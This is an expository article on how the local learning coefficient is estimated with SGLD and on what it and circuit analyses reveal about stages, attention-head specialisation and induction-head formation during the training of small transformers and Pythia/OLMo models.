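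Companies, however, train language models by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Murfet says no theorem justifies carrying the prediction over to gradient descent. Researchers can expect similar stages in ordinary training and check whether they occur, so λ's usefulness for tracking training is an empirical question.

### From the volume law to an estimator

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of parameters, because the low-loss region is a vanishingly small part of the space. Random sampling offers a way around this. Suppose one draws parameter settings near the minimum with probability proportional to $e^{-aK}$, where K is the increase in loss and the number a sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the volume grows as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, the probability of drawing a setting with loss increase ε is proportional to

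$$\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\,e^{-a\varepsilon}$$

This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is λ/a. Multiplying the average loss increase by a therefore gives λ.

The estimator applies this result, with a = nβ:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\Big)$$

The average, written $\mathbb{E}$, runs over parameter settings w drawn from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

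The factor β is the inverse temperature, a name from physics, where colder systems stay closer to their lowest energy. The last term makes settings far from the trained parameters unlikely, and the localization strength γ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance.

In 2013 Watanabe showed that β = 1/log n is the right choice for estimating the learning coefficient of a whole model. Lau and colleagues added the localizing term, which keeps the samples near one chosen minimum, and a sampling method fast enough for large networks. Furman and Lau tested the estimator in simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters whose true λ is known.

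If the multiplicity m is above 1, the estimate approaches λ slowly as nβ grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives that the estimate falls below λ by about (m − 1)/log(nβ). For the loss u²v², where λ is 0.5, the shortfall is about 0.11 at nβ = 10,000. The paper proposes repeating the estimate at several temperatures, plotting the results against 1/log(nβ) and extrapolating to zero.

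### SGLD, step by step

The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with noise added. It starts from a copy of the trained parameters. At every step, the program draws a random batch B of training text, records the model's loss on it and computes the gradient of that loss. It then changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\,n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\gamma\,(w^* - w) + \mathcal{N}(0,\eta)$$

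where η is the step size.

The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss, as in training. The term with γ pulls them back towards their starting values, and the pull grows with distance. The last term adds random noise, drawn separately for each parameter with variance η. The noise keeps the parameters moving around the minimum instead of settling at a low point, and over many small steps the distribution of their values approximates p(w).

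The program repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, producing a chain of parameter settings. The early part of a chain has not yet spread out from the starting point, so the researcher discards it (the "burn-in"). Several chains start from the same parameters with different random numbers, and the differences between their results give an idea of the error. Finally, the researcher averages the recorded losses over all chains, subtracts the loss at the trained parameters and multiplies by nβ. "A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking" lists four to eight chains as typical, each with 100 to 500 discarded steps and 200 to 1,000 recorded ones. Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps in some experiments and kept only the last tenth.

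Using a small batch at each step greatly reduces computation, but Furman and Lau note that it gives up the mathematical guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution. Some SGLD variants adapt the step size to each parameter, and *From Global to Local* (2025) found one of these the most effective of five samplers.

### An example with numbers

For a loss made of simple parabolas, one can work out exactly what the estimator returns. Let the loss increase be $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \mu_i u_i^2$, where $u_i$ is the displacement in direction i and $\mu_i$ the curvature there, and write a for nβ. The samples in each direction then follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(aμ + γ). The average loss increase from that direction is ½μ/(aμ + γ), and multiplying by a and summing gives

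$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{a\mu_i}{a\mu_i + \gamma}$$

Ji and colleagues use this formula and identify it as half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a term the physicist David MacKay used in 1992.

Suppose three directions have curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0, and a = 100. The true λ is 1 because each of the two curved directions adds one half, however slight its curvature. The table shows how far the samples typically move in each direction (their standard deviation) and how much that direction adds to the estimate.

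| Curvature μ | Spread, γ = 1 | Adds, γ = 1 | Spread, γ = 100 | Adds, γ = 100 | True share of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.495 | 0.07 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.250 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | about 0.75 | | about 0.25 | 1 |

At γ = 100, the pull towards the starting point keeps the samples within nearly the same narrow range in all three directions. They hardly move far enough along the gently curved direction to raise the loss, so that direction looks unused.

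The ratio γ/a acts as a threshold for curvature. A direction with curvature γ/a contributes half of its true share to the estimate, one with much greater curvature contributes almost all of it, and one with much less contributes almost nothing. If γ is so large that every direction lies far below the threshold, the estimate is roughly a/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, and no longer reflects how many directions the loss constrains.

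Weakening the pull to γ = 0.01 raises the estimate to 0.995, but the samples spread about ten units in the unused direction. This is harmless in a true parabola, but in a real network a move that large could take the parameters to a region where the model computes something else. Raising a to 10,000 at γ = 1 also gives 0.995, and the samples spread no further than before in any direction. "A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking" accordingly recommends raising nβ before strengthening the pull.

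### Choosing the step size, β and γ

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. In the example with γ = 1, a step size of 0.001 lets the samples in the steepest direction reach their full variance within 200 steps. By then the samples in the gentle direction have only a third of their eventual variance, so a chain of 200 steps would underestimate λ. A step size of 0.02 is faster, but the jumps are so large that the steepest direction contributes about 1.0 instead of 0.5. Above about 0.04, the parameters in that direction move further away at every step, and the loss grows without limit.

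The steepest direction limits the step size, and the gentlest direction that matters determines how many steps the chain needs. Lau and colleagues advise lengthening the chain until the recorded loss stops rising. They also calculate how often an exact sampling method would have accepted the same steps, and aim for an average acceptance rate between 90 and 95%.

Choosing β is also a compromise. A larger nβ brings the estimate closer to the theoretical limit, but it also strengthens the gradient term, which requires smaller steps. For a million training examples, Watanabe's formula gives an nβ of about 72,000. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) used values of 23 and 30 in its transformer experiments, roughly what the formula would give for a hundred or so examples. Its samples therefore ranged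 more widely than they would have at the formula's value, unless a strong pull toward the trained weights kept them close.

Lau and colleagues suggest setting γ between 1 and 10. A small γ lets the chain drift into other regions, while the pull from a large γ can overwhelm the gradient. The estimate can depend heavily on γ. "A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking" reports that estimates for the same trained network differed by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's settings changed, and that the logarithm of the estimate varied linearly with the logarithm of γ. It concludes that researchers must hold the settings constant when they compare estimates.

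This advice is hard to follow across model sizes. Lau and colleagues stress that the settings must be tuned separately for each size, because larger models tend to need smaller steps. In their experiments on simplified networks, the step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ at about a thousand parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ at 100 million, and the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000. They could keep γ at 1 throughout and compare the results with known values, but nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. If a larger model also needs a different γ or nβ, the threshold γ/nβ changes, and a difference between two estimates may come from the settings alone.

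### Checkpoints that are not minima

The whole derivation assumes that the trained parameters sit at a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training usually does not, and the loss there still slopes downwards in some direction. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the effect for a loss that is a pure slope of steepness g. In the notation used here, the estimate is

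$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2 g^2}{\gamma}$$

The estimate is negative because the samples move to lower losses than the one at the start. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a direction with slope g = 0.01 contributes −1, which reduces the 0.75 from the example above to −0.25. A researcher can tell from a negative total that something is wrong, but a slope of 0.005 would contribute only −0.25 and leave a total of 0.5, which looks reasonable. A stronger pull reduces this error but, as the example showed, makes the estimate undercount directions in which the loss rises gently.

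Another estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019, doesn't need the loss at the starting point. It multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² to estimate λ, since the gamma distribution has variance λ/a². Slopes distort this estimate too, but they raise it instead of lowering it. Differences between batches also add to the variance. Cai estimates this batch noise by measuring the loss on several batches at the same parameter setting, and then subtracts it. At one checkpoint of a small image classifier, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Cai treats the localization strength as part of what the estimate measures, as well as a way to keep the sampler stable.

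### Refined LLCs for one component or one kind of data

The LLC describes a whole model on its whole training distribution. To study internal structure, Wang and colleagues defined refined LLCs, which restrict the measurement in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds all others at their trained values. The data-refined LLC varies all parameters but measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code. One can also combine the two restrictions.

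Write V for the chosen component's parameters, v for a setting of them, u* for the fixed values of all the others and q′ for the chosen data. The combined version, $\lambda(w^*; V, q')$, is the exponent in the volume law for settings v near their trained values v*, with the loss measured on q′. The samples come from

$$p(v) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L'_n(u^*, v) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v - v^*\rVert^2\right)$$

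where $L'_n$ is the average loss on n examples of q′. In practice the program runs SGLD as before but applies each update only to the component's parameters, and takes both the gradients and the recorded losses from q′.

A model with two parameters, u and v, illustrates how the refined LLCs distinguish between datasets and between components. Suppose the loss on English text rises as u², the loss on code rises as v², and the training data is an equal mixture of the two. The ordinary LLC is 1, and the LLC measured on English alone is 1/2. The refined LLC of the component v is 1/2 on code and 0 on English, which correctly shows that v affects only the loss on code.

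The values for single components do not add up to the value for the model. In the loss (u + v)², each parameter alone has a refined LLC of 1/2, because moving it while the other stays fixed raises the loss. The two together also have 1/2, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Measuring them one at a time would miss this redundancy. In the loss u²v², at the point where both parameters are zero, each alone has a refined LLC of 0, but the two together have 1/2, which is more than the sum. Single-component measurements therefore miss some interactions between components, much as ablating one head can miss the backup heads that replace it.

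Restricting the data also makes it more likely that the loss slopes at the model's parameters. A model trained on mixed text may be close to a minimum of its average loss, but its loss on code could usually be lowered further if its loss on other text were allowed to rise. The loss on code alone therefore slopes at those parameters, and the volume law does not strictly apply.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they typically measure at points that are not minima and cannot guarantee the accuracy of the values in transformers. They still expect a head with a higher estimate than another to have a higher true refined LLC. The formula for parabolas shows when this can fail. Suppose the loss constrains one head in a single direction of curvature 1, and another in three directions of curvature 0.01. Their true values are 0.5 and 1.5. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the estimates are about 0.50 and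 0.75, in the right order. At γ = 100 they are about 0.25 and 0.015, in the wrong order.

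## What the measures found in transformers of three million parameters

Nobody knows the true LLC of a trained transformer, so researchers could test the estimates only indirectly. In transformers small enough to study in other ways, they checked whether the estimates changed when something else in the model did. Most of this work came from one group of researchers around the organisation Timaeus and Daniel Murfet at the University of Melbourne. Two of the three main studies analyse the same training run.

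### A language model with sixteen heads

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the LLC through the training of a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. They chose this design because Elhage, Olsson and their colleagues had already found induction heads in it. The residual stream has 256 dimensions, and the vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, a tenth of GPT-2's. The sixteen heads hold about half a million of the 3.36 million parameters. Most of the remaining parameters convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens.

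Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile. The researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis. At each one they estimated the LLC with SGLD, reusing the same batches and random noise each time to make the curve smoother.

The researchers then divided training into stages. A program fitted a smooth curve through the estimates and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. It placed a boundary at each plateau, where the slope was zero or, if the curve flattened without turning, came within a chosen tolerance of zero. The idea comes from Bayesian learning, in which the learner stays near one solution for a while and then switches to another. The boundaries depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of a logarithm and the tolerance. Once the researchers had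 fixed these, the program found the boundaries without any information about what the model could do or how its heads behaved.

### The five stages

| Stage | Training steps | Tokens seen by the end | Change that accompanied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | 0.09 billion | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | 0.67 billion | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
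| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.87 billion | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 1.7 billion | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | 5.1 billion | None found |

The evidence for LM1 comes from bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring tokens. Let $\tilde q(t'|t)$ be the frequency with which token t′ follows token t in the training data, and $p(t')$ the probability that the model gives to t′ at a position where the current token is t. The bigram score is the average over many positions of

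$$-\sum_{t'} \tilde q(t'|t)\,\log p(t')$$

The bigram score is lowest when the model's predictions match the bigram frequencies. It reached its minimum near the end of LM1, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value, then rose because the model began using more context than bigrams capture.

During LM1, the model made almost no use of its positional embeddings, the vectors that encode where a token stands in the text. Zeroing them had a negligible effect on the loss until about step 900 and a growing effect after that. In LM2, the model also became much better at predicting the last token of common three- and four-token sequences. Some of this could have come from a general improvement in using context, so Hoogland and colleagues divided the loss at the same position in ordinary text by the loss on these sequences, and found that the ratio rose sharply.

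The induction circuit formed over the next two stages. In LM3, two heads in the first layer began to attend strongly to the previous token. In LM4, prefix-matching scores rose in two heads of the second layer, and the loss late in a text fell relative to the loss early in it. LM4 ran from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, roughly in line with the 1 to 3 billion at which Olsson and colleagues' small models changed.

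The stages don't match the events as closely as they appear to in the table. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to share directions in the residual stream during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. The LLC fell in LM3, and the researchers could not explain why, though they suspected an interaction between heads. Four more training runs, with different random starting points and data orders, also went through LM1 to LM4. In three of the five runs the program split LM5 in two, but the estimates were too noisy late in training to support any conclusion. Wang and colleagues later did three training runs with the same recipe and reported that some had no LM3, because the LLC of the whole model never fell.

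At step 900, a one-layer model, which cannot form the induction circuit, went through the same changes as the two-layer model: its bigram score reached a minimum, and it began to use position. These changes came at the first plateau of the LLC curve in the two-layer model but at the second in the one-layer model. The researchers did not investigate why. Even in two models this similar, the order of the plateaus was not enough to tell which changes happened at each one.

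Curvature was less informative. In the language model, the Hessian trace (the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions) changed at the LM1–LM2 and LM3–LM4 boundaries but did not distinguish LM2 from LM3. It also kept rising after LM4, when the LLC had mostly levelled off. Wang and colleagues still found it easier to tune than the LLC.

### Stages in a regression model

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the analysis on a transformer with 51,717 parameters, which has two layers of four attention heads, plus MLP layers. Each input is a series of examples (x, y) in which y is a weighted sum of the four numbers in x, plus noise. These weights change only between series, so the model has to infer them from the earlier examples. This is also a form of in-context learning, but one for which statisticians know the best possible method.

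In the first stage, up to step 1,000, the model learned to predict values near zero, which is the best guess without using the examples. It then learned to use them. In the third and fourth stages, from step 40,000 to 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The LLC fell markedly over the same period. The researchers found no notable change in the fifth stage.

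Many of the weights that rescale the residual stream before the output shrank towards zero, although nothing in the training procedure penalised large weights. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains the fall in λ. If such a weight is exactly zero, the parameters that multiply the rescaled value no longer affect the prediction, which lowers λ, but the weights only came close to zero. The usual account of Bayesian phase transitions does not cover stages in which λ falls, since it describes switches to solutions with a higher λ.

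Hessian statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries in the regression model. Two of the four were visible in the loss curve, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) was not needed to find them. The LLC was more useful in the language model because the loss curve there did not clearly show the stages.

### How the heads separated

A stage boundary shows only when a change occurred. To find where in the network it occurred, Wang and colleagues estimated the refined LLC of each of the sixteen heads throughout the first language-model run.

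Wang and colleagues needed an independent account of what each head does. Hoogland and colleagues had already used attention scores to identify two previous-token heads and two induction heads. For each of the others, Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average and found the thousand predictions that worsened most in 100,000 samples of text. A program checked whether each prediction continued a repeated sequence, closed a bracket or completed a familiar sequence of tokens. They classed eleven heads as multigram heads, a multigram being a common sequence whose tokens need not be adjacent, such as "Associated Press", "prevent … from" or a pair of brackets. The remaining head attends almost entirely to the current token, and its role remained unclear. The evidence for some labels is modest. The program could explain 98% of the affected predictions as bracket-matching for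 one head but only 23% for another, and the researchers confirmed the second head's label by reading examples.

The refined LLC curves of the sixteen heads looked alike early in training and then diverged. Heads of the same type had curves of similar height and shape, and a clustering algorithm mostly recovered the types from the curves alone. In the second layer, it separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. The match was worse in the first layer, where one multigram head joined the previous-token and current-token heads when the algorithm was set to form two groups. The standard tests of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer, so the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The groups fitted to this run also sorted the heads of the other three runs, with a few errors.

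In the second layer, heads whose behaviour fits a short rule, such as induction or bracket-matching, ended with lower refined LLCs than heads that had memorised more distinct multigrams. This is what one would expect if the refined LLC measures how much information a head's parameters hold.

The sampler's settings complicate this reading. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, which puts the curvature threshold γ/nβ at about 7. If the loss around a head were a sum of parabolas, a direction with curvature 1 would contribute only 13% of its true share. The estimates therefore resemble a weighted count of steep directions more than the exponent in the volume law, though they may still be useful for telling heads apart.

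Ablation recovered much of the same information with less computation. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated text, and the final ranking of heads by the resulting damage nearly matched their ranking by refined LLC. Ablation also showed more clearly that one first-layer head had an unusual role early in training, when it attended to spaces. The refined LLC better distinguished the current-token head and one of the two induction heads.

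### Code and prose

Wang and colleagues next compared refined LLCs on computer code and general text. They expected multigram heads to have lower values on code, because many English phrases are rare there, and induction heads to have higher values, because code constantly repeats variable names and syntax. Both expectations held in the second layer.

The experiment also showed a difference between the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer and head number, both counted from zero). Their refined LLCs were nearly identical on general text at the end of training, but 1:6 had a much higher value on code. The researchers inferred that 1:6 specialised in patterns common in code, and then examined the predictions that worsened most when they ablated each head. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 were closer to ordinary prose.

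On code, the curve for 1:7 also peaked several thousand steps before the curve for 1:6, which suggested that the two heads had formed at different times. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each head in turn and tracking in-context learning in the rest of the model. Whichever head they removed, in-context learning improved when the other head's curve peaked. In both cases the refined LLC suggested something about a head that could not be told from its type, and an intervention then supported it. The timing test is the more convincing of the two because it compares numbers and does not depend on how someone interprets a selection of examples.

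### The multigram circuit

A single head can complete a simple three-token pattern, but nested brackets and other longer patterns may require heads in both layers to be used together. Wang and colleagues expected any such combination to begin at about LM3, because the two-layer model behaved much like a one-layer model until then.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer and computed a refined LLC using its predictions as the data, in place of the real next tokens. The values then reflected how much each head contributed to the simple patterns that a one-layer model can predict. During LM3, these values began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads and rise in the second layer's. The fall was surprising because ablation showed that the first-layer heads were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. The researchers proposed that these heads were losing some of their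 simple patterns and starting to supply information to the second layer.

Head 0:7 fitted this proposal. At step 8,500, removing it made the model worse at completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, removing it mainly impaired bracket-matching, as did removing 1:5, a bracket-matching head in the second layer. The handling of simple patterns also moved between layers. Predicting "ago" after "years" depended on a first-layer head at step 8,500 and on a second-layer head at the end.

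Wang and colleagues tested the connection by path patching, which alters what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5. On synthetic sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss on the closing bracket, and the effect appeared at the time the refined LLCs had indicated. For a single pair of brackets, the same replacement hurt performance somewhat during LM4 but very little by the end of training.

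The weights supplied a second test. Let $W_{OV}$ be the matrix that determines what an earlier head writes to the residual stream, and $W_{QK}$ the matrix with which a later head compares queries and keys. The K-composition score of the pair is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the later head's keys depend on the directions in which the earlier head writes. During LM4 it rose in step between the multigram heads of the two layers, while it fell between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads.

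The researchers named this pattern of cooperation the multigram circuit. Evidence that the two groups of heads work together comes from three kinds of measurement, but the circuit is much less well understood than induction. The path-patching test covered only one second-layer head, on artificial sentences, and Wang and colleagues did not work out the algorithm the heads use to match nested brackets.

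### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

The results on stages and head types show that the LLC changes along with structure. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) asked in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* whether the LLC could also help explain why one solution replaces another. They used a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters and a version of the regression problem in which the hidden weights come from a fixed list of M possibilities, called tasks.

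Two methods do well on this problem. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the weights from the examples alone and works for any task. With X for the earlier inputs, Y for their outputs and σ² for the variance of the noise, its estimate is

$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The other method memorises the M tasks and averages them, giving task $t_m$ a weight proportional to

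$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

so that tasks consistent with the examples count most. Memorisation is more accurate on the M tasks and worse on new ones. Its advantage shrinks as M grows.

With very few tasks, the transformers went straight to memorisation. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression, and their error on new tasks fell. Later they moved towards memorisation, and the error rose again. With 362 or more tasks, they reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended. Panwar and colleagues had already reported this temporary shift towards a general solution, and Carroll and colleagues set out to explain it.

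Their explanation uses the Bayesian trade-off between loss and λ. If memorisation's loss is lower by Δℓ but its λ is higher by Δλ, then, ignoring smaller terms, a Bayesian learner prefers ridge regression only while $n\,\Delta\ell < \Delta\lambda\,\log n$. With few tasks, memorisation should have both the lower loss and the lower λ, so the learner never prefers ridge regression. With very many tasks, Δℓ is so small that the learner switches to memorisation extremely late.

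The LLC estimates mostly agreed with the theory. Among the transformers that ended up memorising, the estimate rose with the number of tasks. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary general solution began to appear. But the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers had not expected from the theory. They suspected that those transformers had memorised the tasks only approximately.

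The test is also incomplete because Carroll and colleagues measured only fully trained transformers and took the value for ridge regression from models trained on many tasks. They did not measure the LLC of a model while it was passing through the general solution. The theory also implies that transformers should eventually stop using ridge regression, however many tasks they are trained on. Carroll and colleagues could not say whether the transformers that kept using it lacked capacity, needed more training, or do not learn as a Bayesian learner would.

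### What made these models easy to check

With only sixteen heads, a researcher can plot every curve and read examples for every head. There are only 64 pairs of a first-layer and a second-layer head, so a researcher can also inspect every composition score. Pythia-12B, by comparison, has 1,440 heads and about a million pairs in different layers. Except in the regression experiments, the small models also have no MLP layers, so they lack a large part of what a transformer normally computes with. Their small vocabulary makes individual bigrams more frequent, which Hoogland and colleagues suspect made the plateau after LM1 more prominent.

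The researchers also knew from earlier work what to look for. For the induction circuit, earlier studies had provided a behavioural test, a score for each of its two kinds of head, and a known effect on the loss. For regression, the researchers could compare the transformer's predictions with the best possible ones, calculated from formulas.

The small model's checkpoints were about a million tokens apart. If a Pythia model passed through stages LM3 and LM4 after the same numbers of tokens, its public checkpoints would include only one from LM4, at step 512, and none from LM3. A researcher could easily estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at that checkpoint, but could not identify a plateau from a single estimate.

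### Stages matched to events afterwards

All this evidence can be criticized as retrospective, because none of the three studies predicted a transition before it happened. The researchers located the stage boundaries in a finished training run and then searched for changes that coincided with them. LM2 alone covers a sevenfold increase in training steps, and anyone who tracks enough quantities will find some that change over a period that long. When the researchers found no such changes, as in LM5, they left the stage uninterpreted.

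Hoogland and colleagues' method finds boundaries between stages without a prior theory of the mechanism. They see this as its advantage over measures designed for one circuit, but accept that someone must still interpret each change afterwards. They say they have not shown a causal link between the LLC and structure. The repeated runs do make coincidence less likely, at least for the early boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other transformers will go through the same stages.

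Wang and colleagues have a better answer, because they twice used the refined LLC to form a hypothesis that they then tested by other means, once about head 1:6 and once about the multigram circuit. Both predictions were about what an existing model contained, not what a model would learn next. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between fields. They describe developmental interpretability, the programme these studies belong to, as chiefly an attempt to explain how structure forms, and they treat predicting a model's properties before training ends as the aim of a separate line of research.

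The stage method could not easily provide such a forecast in its present form, because a plateau can be recognised only after the curve has left it, and the smoothing uses both earlier and later checkpoints. The inequality in Carroll and colleagues' explanation is closer to a forecasting tool. If Δℓ and Δλ are known, it gives the number of examples at which a Bayesian learner would switch. They used it only to predict how the pattern should vary with the number of tasks, because nobody has worked out how to convert a number of examples in Bayesian learning into steps of gradient descent.

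## Circuits and features followed through training in models of different sizes

Researchers used a single curve to divide the training of the three-million-parameter models into stages, then looked for what had changed inside the model at each boundary. To compare model sizes, researchers can instead start with a task that all the models learn, find the circuit that performs it at every checkpoint, and compare the circuits. Curt Tigges and colleagues did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They found that abilities and the heads that support them appear after similar numbers of tokens at every size, and that models of different sizes use much the same algorithm. But the individual heads that carry it out change during training, and larger models use more components.

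### Extracting a circuit at each checkpoint

The four tasks are simple enough for small models, and earlier studies had examined how other models perform them. In the best known, indirect object identification, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the greater-than task, the model should complete a date range plausibly. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next two digits should exceed 32. The other two tasks test whether the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are") and a pronoun that matches the usual gender of a name.

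Each prompt has a corrupted version with a different correct answer. In the corrupted version of the sentence about the drink, Mary is the giver. Performance on this task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" on the original prompt, averaged over 70 examples.

Tigges and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still gives the right answer when every connection outside it carries the signal from the corrupted prompt. Pythia-2.8B has about half a million pairs of components in different layers, far too many to patch one at a time at 154 checkpoints. The researchers therefore used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of every patch from the model's gradients. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write the estimate for a single component c as

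$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{\,z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ is the component's output on the original prompt x, $a_c(x')$ its output on the corrupted prompt, L the performance measure, and z and z′ the embeddings of the two prompts. If corruption moves the output by 2 units and L falls by 0.1 per unit, the estimated effect is −0.2. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero even when a full patch has a large effect, so the method averages the gradient over m points between z and z′. For a connection, the method multiplies the change in the sender's output by the averaged gradient at the receiver's input.

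A program then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. Even with this shortcut, Tigges and colleagues lacked the compute to extract circuits from the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, so they measured only how well those two performed the tasks.

### When abilities and heads appear

All the models except Pythia-70M, the weakest, ended training with about the same performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the greater-than task, every model above 160 million parameters learned at roughly the same rate. On the indirect object identification task, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as slowly as Pythia-160M.

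To find out what determined the pace of learning, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit on how much they behaved like induction heads, successor heads, name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads. Successor heads take an item in a sequence, such as "Thursday", and raise the probability of the next one. Name-mover heads attend to a name and copy it into the prediction. Copy-suppression heads attend to an earlier word that the model already predicts will come next, and lower its probability.

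In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models could do the greater-than task immediately afterward. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement in identifying indirect objects. This agreement across models is fairly coarse, because the window contains only three Pythia checkpoints, 2.1 billion tokens apart, and one model could form its name-mover heads at three times the token count of another and still fall inside it. The two largest models learned more slowly, perhaps because their heads formed later, but Tigges and colleagues could not check this without circuits for those models.

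They also had only one training run for each size. Trott used nine at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each of the five respects in which Trott would match components between models corresponds to a kind of claim:

| Respect | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that do X |
| Developmental | Heads that do X form after about 2 billion tokens |
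| Positional | Heads that do X sit halfway through the network |
| Relational | Heads that do X stand in the layer after heads that do Y |
| Configurational | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space |

Trott considers functional agreement the only necessary kind, since two systems can perform the same function in different ways. Agreement in the other respects makes it more plausible that the mechanisms are the same. Trott reads earlier work as showing that induction heads agree across models in the first four respects.

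For the experiment, Trott chose the simpler previous-token heads and measured how much attention each head pays to the token just before the current one, over the n tokens of a sentence:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}A_{t,\,t-1}$$

The sentences came from ten English stories of about a thousand words each. In each training run, Trott tracked the highest value that any head reached. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 runs accounted for 95% of the variation and rose between steps 512 and 2,000. Curves from runs of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, and curves from runs of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95.

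The rise consistently began slightly earlier in larger models, and it was steeper and reached a higher peak. The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they formed in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others, and across model sizes they only somewhat tended to form near the middle of the network. A researcher who had found these heads in one run could therefore predict when they would form in another, but would have to search for them again. Trott recorded only where the heads attend and removed none of them, so the experiment does not show that they have the same function in every run.

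All these models belong to one family and learned from the same text. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, kept the size at roughly one billion parameters and compared models that differ in other ways. These were Pythia-1B, the conventional transformer OLMo 1B, and OLMoE, a "mixture of experts" that has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the position an induction head should attend to was at least 50 times its typical attention elsewhere, a ratio called selectivity.

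Pythia-1B had three or more such heads by about 6 billion tokens, OLMoE by 20 billion and OLMo by 23 billion. These figures are upper limits because Xu examined at most ten checkpoints per model, and OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion. Xu separately checked Pythia-1B at step 1,000 and found a head with a selectivity of 125, so the first induction heads formed before 2.1 billion tokens, which fits the earlier Pythia results. Reaching three heads is also harder for OLMo than for the others, since its finished model has only three by this test. Even so, the times differ more among these three models than among Pythia models of different sizes.

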